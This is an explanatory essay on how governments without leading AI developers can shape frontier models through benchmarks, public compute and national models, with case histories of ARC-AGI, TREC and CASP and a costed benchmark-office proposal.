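# Benchmarks, public compute and national models: how governments can influence frontier AI

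## Three ways a government can try to shape frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and translate a contract, whereas earlier AI programs mostly did one job each. A few companies build these models, and nearly all of them are under the authority of the US or Chinese government. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which the top fifty models all come from those two countries.

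A government without such a company at home can still buy some influence, mainly in three ways. It can pay for benchmarks, which are tests that developers (the companies that train frontier models) try to do well on. It can pay for public compute, which is AI computing capacity that the state owns, funds or subsidises. It can also pay for a national model, which people at home build with state funding or under state direction. All three draw on the same budgets, but they affect different stages of a model's development.

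### How a frontier model comes about

Developers start by collecting text, images and audio from across the internet. They remove duplicates and harmful material, and try to balance subjects and languages. Outsiders with good material, such as a national library or a public broadcaster, can offer or withhold it at this stage, and copyright and privacy law also apply.

Pre-training comes next. A model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. For a language model, the training program shows the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment (a token), compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly. It does this trillions of times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands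 of specialised chips. It estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The processing power that goes into all this is compute, and the unit for counting it is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying 2.5 by 4. A common rule of thumb for the total in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper and 40 per cent of that in practice. Then 50,000 such chips would finish the run in about two months, and 500 would need more than fifteen years.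 This is why control over chips matters so much at this stage: a government can withhold them from others, subsidise them for its own researchers, or buy them itself.

Pre-training produces a base model that continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. Developers then fine-tune it on worked examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so reinforcement learning can run with little human labour. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

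A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. MMLU, for example, consists of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and the score is the share of right answers. Leading models had passed 90 per cent by the end of 2025. Anyone who writes a test that developers care about can influence the cycle of testing and adjusting models without owning any chips. This cycle has also become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, while earlier gains came mostly from larger models and longer pre-training.

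Before release, developers add filters, search and other tools, and test the finished system for dangerous abilities. A state institute can ask to take part in the testing, or a law can require it. The developer then chooses how to release the model. If the model is closed, the developer keeps its weights (the trained parameters) on servers it controls, sells access over the internet, and can stop selling it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and run them. One example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, but it is of little use without the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for Kimi K3.

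Governments have two more ways to shape AI once a model is released. They can impose an access condition, a rule that requires a test result before an AI product can be sold or bought. They can also take an open-weight model and train it further on local material. Most countries with sovereign AI programmes do this, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it costs single-digit millions of dollars per model. Other national models are trained from scratch. India's government supports Sarvam, a family of models trained on Indian languages for uses such as health and education.

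### Four aims that are easy to confuse

Officials often use the word "sovereignty" to mean everything a country might want from AI. The word covers at least four aims, and money spent on one may do nothing for another.

A government may want to influence what models are good at. Frontier models tend to do worse in languages that appear less often in their training data, so Thailand's health ministry has good reason to want the next American model to handle Thai case notes better than the last one. The ministry does not need to own the model for that to happen, but someone at the developer has to decide that the improvement is worth the effort.

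A government can learn more about what models can do by running its own tests. Developers keep much of this information to themselves, and impressive test scores often overstate how a model performs in ordinary use. In July 2026, British and American state evaluators put Kimi K3 through a simulated attack on a corporate network. The model completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. This finding is useful to a cyber agency because any attacker can download Kimi K3, but it gives the agency no control over the model.

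A government can also try to keep its country's access to frontier models. A hospital or tax office that has rebuilt its work around a foreign model depends on that model staying available. Claude Fable 5, from the American developer Anthropic, was unavailable to users abroad from mid-June to 1 July 2026 after an order from the US Commerce Department. A country can prepare by arranging a fallback, the best model it could still use if a foreign supplier cut it off.

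Finally, jurisdiction means that a country's own courts and regulators can give orders to whoever runs the model, inspect the data that passes through it and punish a breach. Keeping the servers inside the country achieves this only partly, because a ministry that uses them may still depend on a company that must obey the US government. About 70 per cent of the national projects in the Center for a New American Security's index involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

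These aims can conflict. The United Arab Emirates obtained advanced American chips by accepting US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, giving up some freedom of action at home for better equipment. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, describes a similar trade-off among control, access to the best systems and a coherent national policy, and argues that no state can maximize all three. Even a benchmark that works perfectly may result in a foreign model that writes excellent Thai but that a foreign government can still switch off. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a country runs on its own machines, but the country has no say over what the next version will be good at.

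### What the United States and China can do that others cannot

A government with frontier developers within its borders can act on them directly, by taxing or licensing them, demanding to see a model before release, or forbidding an export. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China from October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and sorted countries into three tiers, with eighteen close allies in the top one. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025 before its main obligations took effect, but the underlying export law remained and was the basis for the order of June 2026. The same month an executive order set up a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. China has its own export controls and could use them to stop its companies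 from publishing the weights of future models. Many other countries now count on having those weights as insurance.

Even these two do not control everything. Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them also come from abroad. Still, they are in a much stronger position than a middle power, which here means a state with real economic weight but no leading frontier developer, such as France, Canada, India or Japan. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a state has to govern models that companies build elsewhere, and that it can neither license nor tax those companies. France and Canada are borderline cases, because the French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere do train general-purpose models. Outside estimates place both companies' training runs below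 10²⁶ operations, the threshold used in both California's frontier AI law and the study. Domestic talent does not guarantee a domestic frontier developer either. DeepMind began in London, but it belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its best models are American products.

Lawmaking has so far done little to close the gap. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they mapped are legally binding. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

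Middle powers have leverage over AI developers through their customers. Developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a commercial reason to keep serving foreign buyers and to care what those buyers and their regulators ask for. Benchmarks and access conditions both depend on this leverage. But the leverage is over companies, and a company's own government may still order it to stop serving a foreign customer it wants to keep.

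### The gap in money and machines

Private spending in the United States now far exceeds almost any public budget for AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft told investors in October 2026 and puts their capital spending for the year at $720–740 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) notes that this is nearly three times the level of two years earlier. In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, or about $2.3 billion a day.

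Britain is among the more serious public spenders. Its government has committed £2 billion to expand public compute twentyfold by 2030. At about $1.30 to the pound, the four American companies spend that much in a little over a day. Adding £500 million for the state's Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in domestic firms, and a £1.1 billion hardware plan brings the total to £3.6 billion if none of the money overlaps. The companies spend that much in about two days.

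The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' advantage. Most of their capital spending goes to AI but some does not, as IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) points out, and Amazon's figure in particular covers much besides its cloud business. A good part of the AI spending also goes to answering customers' requests rather than training new models. Government budgets, meanwhile, leave out private investment in the same country. Even cutting the American figure by three-quarters would not change the comparison much.

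Physical capacity is similarly unequal. Song and colleagues estimate that the United States has around 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 15 per cent, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer that anchors Britain's public programme, draws roughly 5 megawatts of power, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. A few states spend far more. The Emirates have reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but their data centres still use American chips, which are subject to American conditions.

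### The dispute over where the money should go

Some people conclude from these numbers that middle powers should fund benchmarks and stop funding national champions, the home companies that states support in the hope of a competitive model. They argue that a state cannot catch up with developers that outspend it so heavily, but that those developers will spend their own money to raise their scores on a test that customers and the press take seriously, and will try harder still if a regulator makes the score a condition of access. They estimate that this would cost around one per cent as much as a national champion. Others argue that only domestic models and chips protect a country, because a good score on a national test is worth nothing once the model is no longer available. After the June 2026 order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might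 disappear overnight. At the Davos meeting in January 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips for AI infrastructure, urged every country to build its own AI infrastructure, as Computer Weekly's *Davos 2026* (2026) reports.

Several analysts accept neither position. Song and colleagues think most countries cannot afford full self-sufficiency and would prioritise secure access to the best available systems and wide use of them. Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power AI policy whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks middle powers were never likely to constrain frontier development and should concentrate on how people use the models. Woodward and Rogoyski favour a mixed portfolio. Domestic capacity to run existing models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and independent testing and the staff to do it would cost tens of millions a year.

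Much of the disagreement arises because the two camps have different aims. Supporters of benchmarks want to direct what models can do, and they assume that access will continue. Those who favour home-built models are concerned with access and jurisdiction, and assume that the home model will be good enough when it is needed. Whether it will be depends on the task. A model two years behind the frontier can sort hospital letters well, but it is much less useful to a grid operator whose attackers have the latest model.

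## How a benchmark changes what developers build

The argument for benchmarks relies on a chain of events. Someone publishes a test. Rival developers, journalists and buyers start to cite it, and developers respond by putting their scores in launch announcements. Their teams then buy or build training data and practice exercises that resemble the test, and the next model scores higher. A government pays only for the first step. Companies have to take the others for their own reasons, and they disclose much less about their training than about their scores.

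### From a published test to a trained model

Buyers and rivals pay attention to scores. *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Fortune 500 executives cite Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic and Google both cite the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This attention gives developers a reason to want good scores, though it doesn't prove that a hospital or a bank chooses its supplier by them.

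Launch announcements are better evidence, because developers write them. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 post introducing its flagship model, gives three scores near the start: 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games without instructions) and 100 per cent on ExploitBench (cybersecurity). For ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI chose the score that Astra reached with the company's own memory features switched on. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the test publisher's neutral set-up. News outlets then compared the 99.9 per cent with the previous model's 7.8 per cent, which came from the neutral set-up. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this comparison too. None of the three tests measures how well a model handles a national language, a legal system or a public service.

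Uptake means that developers regularly use a benchmark to guide training decisions or in published results. Published results are easy to count, but training decisions matter more and are mostly hidden. The ARC-AGI tests offer an unusually good view of those decisions. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first test in 2019, and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 became the first general-purpose model to do well on the original test. OpenAI told the foundation that it had trained the tested version on 75 per cent of the public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed.

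The foundation later found a sign of heavier training on ARC data in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. During testing, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the numbers for those colours in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colour numbering. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the newest test, presents this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data.

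The paper also explains how a developer could prepare a model for the test without seeing any secret questions. The developer uses the model to generate puzzles in the style of the public ones and to solve them. A program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, then repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, most secret questions will resemble something the model has already trained on. The foundation believes this happened with the first two ARC tests, whether or not developers intended it. It infers this from the models' behaviour because it cannot see the companies' training records.

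A test can also change how a company's staff spend their time. The ARC Prize foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses the logs of every public game those two models played to catalogue their mistakes. The analysis prompted OpenAI researchers to look at their newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved an old open problem in mathematics but scored only 7.8 per cent on the games. They found that the test software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest part of the record once a game ran long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two settings from the company's own products raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Nobody had paid or ordered OpenAI to do this work, though it changed only the test conditions and not the model.

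Training for a new subject is a bigger commitment. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models improve in subjects they already know, when a program can check the answers. Collecting the knowledge and building the checks costs money, so the paper expects companies to start with the most profitable fields. A government that publishes a good medical test in Thai reduces the cost of checking but doesn't enlarge the Thai market, so companies may still put other fields first.

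### What earlier public contests achieved

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) turned testing into a way of running research in the 1980s, after American funders had largely lost patience with speech recognition and machine translation. Under what researchers call the common task method, every team works on the same problem with the same training data. A neutral body keeps a held-out test set, meaning questions that it keeps secret so that nobody can train a system on them, and a program works out the scores. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, ran the tests. For speech it used the word error rate:

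WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the system gets wrong, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number of words the speaker said. A transcript with ten mistakes in 100 spoken words has an error rate of 10 per cent. As error rates fell, DARPA moved to harder material, from sentences read aloud with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words to newspaper text and then to telephone conversations.

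Machine translation took a similar course in the 2000s. NIST scored entries in its public tests with BLEU, a measure from IBM researchers that counts how many short word sequences a machine's translation shares with human translations. Google entered in 2005 and came first in both Arabic–English and Chinese–English. Supporters of benchmarks hope for this kind of result, in which a rich company puts its own resources into a public test. But DARPA also paid many of the other teams to do the research, so we can't tell how much the tests would have achieved without the contracts. This matters for a middle power that wants to use benchmarks to influence OpenAI but has no plans to fund its research.

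NIST's tests of search programs are a case where the return has at least been estimated. Before 1991, researchers tested search programs on public collections of at most about 12,000 documents. Building anything much larger cost more than a single team could afford, according to a NIST presentation. In 1991, DARPA asked NIST for a collection of around a million documents. NIST's first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), in 1992, offered about 750,000, along with search requests and human judgements about which documents answered them.

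*Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), which NIST commissioned from the research institute RTI International, put the programme's cost from 1991 to 2009 at $29.0 million in 2009 dollars, or about $1.5 million a year. To estimate the benefits, the team used contingent valuation, asking researchers how much TREC's data, methods and workshops had been worth to them compared with a world without TREC. The 93 American respondents reported benefits worth $105 million in total, and scaling up to other American organisations in the field gave $153 million. With future amounts discounted at 7 per cent a year, the benefits were 3.35 times the costs for the respondents alone and 5.07 times with the other organisations included.

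These ratios measure the value of a shared research tool, which is narrower than influence over what companies build. The respondents had themselves benefited from TREC, and they could only guess what the field would have looked like without it. Still, there are signs of technical progress. One team ran successive versions of its search program on the original 1992 collection and found average gains of 20 to 25 per cent a year. Easier questions can't explain the gains, since the test stayed the same, but the team might have improved its program without TREC.

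The evidence about commercial products is mixed. NIST claims that most commercial search engines now use technology that first appeared at TREC. Respondents to the RTI survey estimated that web searches took about half as long in 2009 as in 1999, and on average they attributed 32 per cent of the improvement to TREC. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving the field, but he told the RTI team that TREC's influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s. By then, the search companies were working with far larger document collections than NIST's. Frontier developers today have a similar advantage over almost any public body that wants to test them.

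In biology, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has run every two years since 1994, with support from the US National Institutes of Health. Laboratories provide the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have worked out but not yet published, so teams cannot train on the answers. The teams predict the shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much of the predicted protein lies close to its true position.

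For about a decade, the best typical CASP scores on the hardest proteins stayed around 40 or lower. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold came close to 60 in 2018, and its successor reached 87 in 2020, with a median of 92.4 across all targets. IFP calls CASP the gold-standard assessment on which AlphaFold depended, which is fair because DeepMind needed a trusted contest to measure its progress and convince biologists. But DeepMind also needed modern neural networks and about 170,000 known protein structures from a public database that laboratories had spent decades filling. Progress was slow for CASP's first 24 years, and the contest could do little to speed it up.

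### Why one ARC test took years and another six months

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but combines several rules, so people take about five minutes. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the controls and the aim.

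| Test | Published | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% for the best program in 2020; 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% for the winner of the 2025 contest | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The later results come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 2025 contest winner had only 4 billion parameters, so the second row compares systems of very different sizes.

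Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow at first, despite early interest. A 2020 contest with only $20,000 in prizes drew 913 teams. The winner used a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) recounts that programs of this kind led the field for years and improved only gradually. Language models did worse. By Chollet's account, GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024.

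Over those years developers relied mainly on larger models and more text, which barely raised the ARC score. Two other techniques helped more. In 2024 a contest entry reached 53.5 per cent by letting a model adjust its weights on the worked examples in each puzzle before it answered. In December 2024 o3 scored 88 per cent by reasoning at length, with an almost unlimited compute budget. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) puts o3's score at 53 per cent after adjusting for compute, which would make o3 about as good as the best contest entry.

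The test probably did not cause this change of method. *ARC-AGI-3* itself traces reasoning models to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, and then to research inside OpenAI. The foundation claims only that its first two tests detected the change early. The models may even have influenced the test, since OpenAI featured ARC prominently in an announcement once it had a model that did well on it.

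When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the leading developers already had reasoning models and could routinely use reinforcement learning to train them on tasks with checkable results. No model scored above 0.5 per cent at launch. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 per cent, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent on 24 July, and Astra reached 62.7 per cent in early September. All these scores come from ARC Prize's own minimal set-up, in which a model keeps its visible notes from one move to the next but loses its private reasoning. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Astra wrote itself unusually compact notes about objects, rules and plans, which is an advantage in this set-up.

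The scoring rule makes progress look more sudden than it is. For each level that a model completes, the score is roughly

(h / a)²

where h is the number of moves a typical successful human player needed and a is the number the model needed. A model that takes twice as many moves as a person gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes a quarter more gets 64 per cent. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the last one carries a third of the points. A model that gets a little further and wastes fewer moves can therefore gain a lot at once. This probably explains only part of the rise, because ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game completely or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people.

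The low launch scores also understated what models could do with better software around them. Software that Duke University researchers wrote for Opus 4.6 raised its score on a variant of one game from zero to 97.1 per cent. Nvidia built a system that, according to TNW, took Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. Astra's score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent by keeping its private reasoning between moves and summarising long games. After OpenAI complained, ARC Prize told The Decoder that it scores every model on the same plain interface to compare them fairly. The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent happened on that interface, so better software from the developers doesn't explain it.

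The foundation tried to make training on similar games less useful by releasing only 25 games, keeping 110 secret, and giving the secret ones different mechanics. Its report on Astra doesn't examine the model's training, so it remains unclear whether developers trained on similar games anyway. There is one hint that the improvement was fairly narrow. Artificial Analysis initially gave Astra the same score on its broad Intelligence Index as the model it replaced, and found it worse at some tasks, including banking support. But the firm released a harder version of the index the next day, so the flat result may partly reflect old tests that no longer distinguished between the best models.

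The two histories suggest that a test can speed up work on an ability that current methods can reach, but does little for one that they can't. This is fairly good news for a ministry that wants better Thai case notes, because models already write many languages well, and improving their Thai mainly takes more Thai text and more practice on medical cases. A ministry that wanted a model to run a hospital without supervision might have to wait as long for progress as Chollet did.

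### Most benchmarks find few users

MMLU and ARC-AGI have been more successful than many benchmarks. In *Mapping Global Dynamics of Benchmark Creation and Saturation in Artificial Intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) charted 3,765 benchmarks for language and image processing. They found that many had never come into wide use and that a large share had moved quickly towards saturation, the point at which top models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Their data predate the current market, in which a handful of developers can choose from thousands of published tests. A new benchmark is probably less likely to be adopted now, although developers may take one from a country with many customers more seriously than one from a university group.

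Difficulty is one reason why benchmarks fail. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how well a single question separates the leading systems:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

In this formula, θ is the difficulty of the question and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is largest when the two are equal and shrinks as the gap between them grows. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become, for instance through contamination (the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data). A question has little value if every model answers it correctly or every model gets it wrong. Until 2024, language models all scored roughly zero on ARC-AGI-1, so developers couldn't use their scores to claim an advantage over rivals.

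A benchmark is useful only while it is neither too hard nor too easy, and that period can be short. Machines outscored people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks from 2019, after about eighteen months. This difficulty-based model leaves out marketing, prestige and the size of a country's market, all of which may matter as much. But it explains why developers may not want to report results on a ministry's test even if excellent doctors wrote excellent questions for it.

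An estimate of the cost of influence based on what MMLU cost to make leaves out the money spent on tests that developers don't adopt. If a test costs $2 million and developers adopt one in ten, each success costs $20 million on average. A government that commissions five such tests has about a 41 per cent chance of at least one success, if the outcomes are independent (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). The one-in-ten rate is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true rate for tests with government backing.

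### Would the scores have risen anyway?

IFP claims that whenever an evaluation comes into wide use, the ability it measures improves. This is mostly true, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that evaluations cause the improvement, because models have been improving at most things. Developers also prefer to report tests on which they expect to make progress, so scores on popular tests would rise even if the tests had no effect on training.

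For GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with outside researchers to translate a set of school science questions into Hausa and other languages. The model's system card, published in 2024, reports a score of 71.4 per cent in Hausa, compared with 6.1 per cent for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The translated test was published alongside these results, so it can hardly have influenced the training of either model, though supporters of benchmarks cite the gain as proof that publishing a test leads to better models. Any further gains in Hausa may come from the test or from whatever raised scores before it was published.

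Esposito and Zhang offer a compact way to state the difficulty:

s = q + ξ + ε / B

The published score s is the sum of the model's true quality q, a systematic distortion ξ from leaks or narrow preparation, and random error ε, which shrinks as the benchmark's validity, B, increases. A government wants its test to raise q but can observe only s. It also needs to know how much q would have risen if it had not funded the test, which the equation does not include.

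The 2024 paper *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, compared more than fifty open-weight models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. Models released after November 2023 did better than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, and the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Developers had apparently learned to prepare their models for this kind of test, though not necessarily by copying the test itself. This is the best evidence that popular benchmarks affect training. It also suggests that the effect can be shallow, since a little extra training was enough for older models to largely catch up.

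*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, by Zhang, Da and colleagues, tested models on more than a thousand new problems that people had written in the style of GSM8K. Several families of models did clearly worse on the new problems than on the originals, which suggests that they had partly memorised GSM8K. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both, so whatever had raised their scores had also made them better at primary-school mathematics. Both studies concern models that are now well behind the frontier, and neither estimates how good the models would have been if GSM8K had never existed.

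The ARC tests suggest that gains on one benchmark may not carry over even to similar ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that models with near-human scores on ARC-AGI-1 did much worse on its successors. Software written for particular games carried over even less. The Duke system raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1 per cent in one game but left it at zero in another. Similarly, a model that improves on a national medical test might do no better in a hospital whose notes are written differently from those in the test.

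A government could measure the effect of its own test better than this. It could have the same experts write questions on two similar subjects, such as heart disease and kidney disease, publish a leaderboard and practice questions for one, and say nothing about the other. It would run both tests on every new model. Suppose that after two years the average score has gone from 40 to 75 on the public subject and from 42 to 65 on the private one. General progress then accounts for roughly 23 points of the rise, and the publicity for about 12:

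(75 − 40) − (65 − 42) = 12

The estimate would be too low if practice on heart disease also made models better at kidney disease, and too high if developers had merely learned the format of the public questions. Doctors could check for the second problem by grading the models' answers on real cases from both wards. The government would have to run the secret test on its own copies of open-weight models, or have the developers of closed models promise not to keep the questions. It would also have to leave kidney patients without a public test for two years, which a health minister may find hard to defend.

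## How a government commissions a benchmark that developers use

Governments have little experience writing tests for language models. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined who wrote the 231 benchmarks that eleven leading developers cited in launch announcements during 2025. Companies employed 44 per cent of the benchmark authors, universities 39 per cent and governments 0.4 per cent. A ministry that wants its own test will therefore have to buy in most of the expertise. The steps are roughly the same whatever the subject of the test.

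### Building the test

A government first looks for a subject that matters to the country and in which developers have little commercial reason to improve their models. *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, proposes diplomacy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks federal agencies to build testbeds for fields such as healthcare and agriculture, but foreign policy is not among them.

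Some subjects that companies neglect already have too many benchmarks. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) counts 401 benchmarks in 152 papers on models that interpret satellite images and similar data. Most appear in only one or two papers. An agriculture ministry that wants better crop maps would probably do more good by backing an existing benchmark than by paying for a new one.

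The next step is to recruit experts to write the questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, drew nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which many academics may have valued more than $500. A health ministry could instead offer doctors credit towards their compulsory training hours.

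Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam first tried their questions on several leading models, and most questions could go forward only if every model failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped improve the wording, and the organisers and a second group of reviewers chose the final set. Reviewers did not have to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers later had outside experts audit samples of 200 questions, and estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer to 15.4 per cent of the public set. In a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18 per cent, or 25 per cent when counting every question on which at least one expert disagreed.

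Keeping only the questions that models fail also tends to keep the questions whose official answers are wrong. Suppose that 5 per cent of the submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and that models fail 95 per cent of those but only 20 per cent of the sound ones. The share of bad questions among the survivors is then

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 20%

A ministry that uses this filter therefore needs to spend more on checking afterwards. It could write minimum standards into the contract, for example by drawing on the quality checklist in *BetterBench* (2024). Regulators can also use the checklist to decide which benchmarks to accept.

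Exam questions are a poor way to test whether a model can process a benefits claim. For work of that kind, the ministry needs a simulated office. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built an imaginary software firm with its own websites, files and chat system, in which other language models play the colleagues. They wrote 175 tasks and divided each into checkpoints worth a certain number of points. The score for a task is

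score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F

where F is 1 if the model passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. A model that earns eight points out of ten gets 40 per cent, because a nearly finished task may still leave an employee with much of the work. The team also had to show, for each task, that a correct solution really did receive full marks.

A health minister can learn little from a score of 60 per cent without knowing what a junior doctor would get. Xu and colleagues did not have the resources to measure human performance. Human scores also depend heavily on who takes the test. On GPQA, a set of science questions designed to be hard to answer by searching the web, experts in the relevant field answered about 65 per cent correctly, while skilled people from other fields managed 34 per cent even with the internet and half an hour or more per question. A ministry should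 recruit a panel that played no part in writing the questions, and publish who they were and how long they had.

The ministry should then run the current models itself, because developers' published scores leave too many gaps. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collects public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but these cover only 23.3 per cent of the possible pairings. Developers that report the same test may also have run it with different software, as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out. Running the models costs little compared with writing the test. The best model in Xu and colleagues' experiments cost about $4.20 a task, or roughly $735 for all 175.

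Finally, the ministry publishes some of the questions, the scoring software and a leaderboard, and keeps other questions secret so that it can later check for contamination. Documentation in English will help even if the questions are in Thai, since the people who choose tests at a developer in San Francisco need to understand the benchmark.

### The TELOS proposal and its costs

In August 2025, IFP published the most detailed plan for a government office of this kind, an essay by Séb Krier and Zhengdong Wang. They call the office TELOS, short for Targeted Evaluations for Long-term Objectives in Science. It would start inside an existing body such as NIST and commission tests from outside experts. It would also accept unsolicited proposals and support existing benchmarks that lack institutional support. It would host a public leaderboard for each finished test, so that developers could see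 which abilities the American government considers a national priority.

The pilot would last twelve months and employ about ten programme managers. In the first three months, a working group of agencies such as the National Institutes of Health and DARPA would hold workshops to choose five problems. One candidate is predicting from early data whether a drug will succeed in its final clinical trials. Nearly 90 per cent of promising drugs fail, and the records that could train a better model are scattered among companies with little reason to share them. TELOS would therefore pay for a shared, anonymised dataset before launching the test. Building the dataset would take much more work than writing exam questions, and the test would have to use trials whose results nobody had yet published.

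The $50 million budget allows $5 million for each of the five tests and another $25 million for staff, workshops and expert advice. Ten managers at $300,000 a year would use only $3 million of that $25 million, and Krier and Wang don't itemise the rest. Including these overheads, each test costs $10 million. If developers adopted two of the five, each adopted test would cost $25 million.

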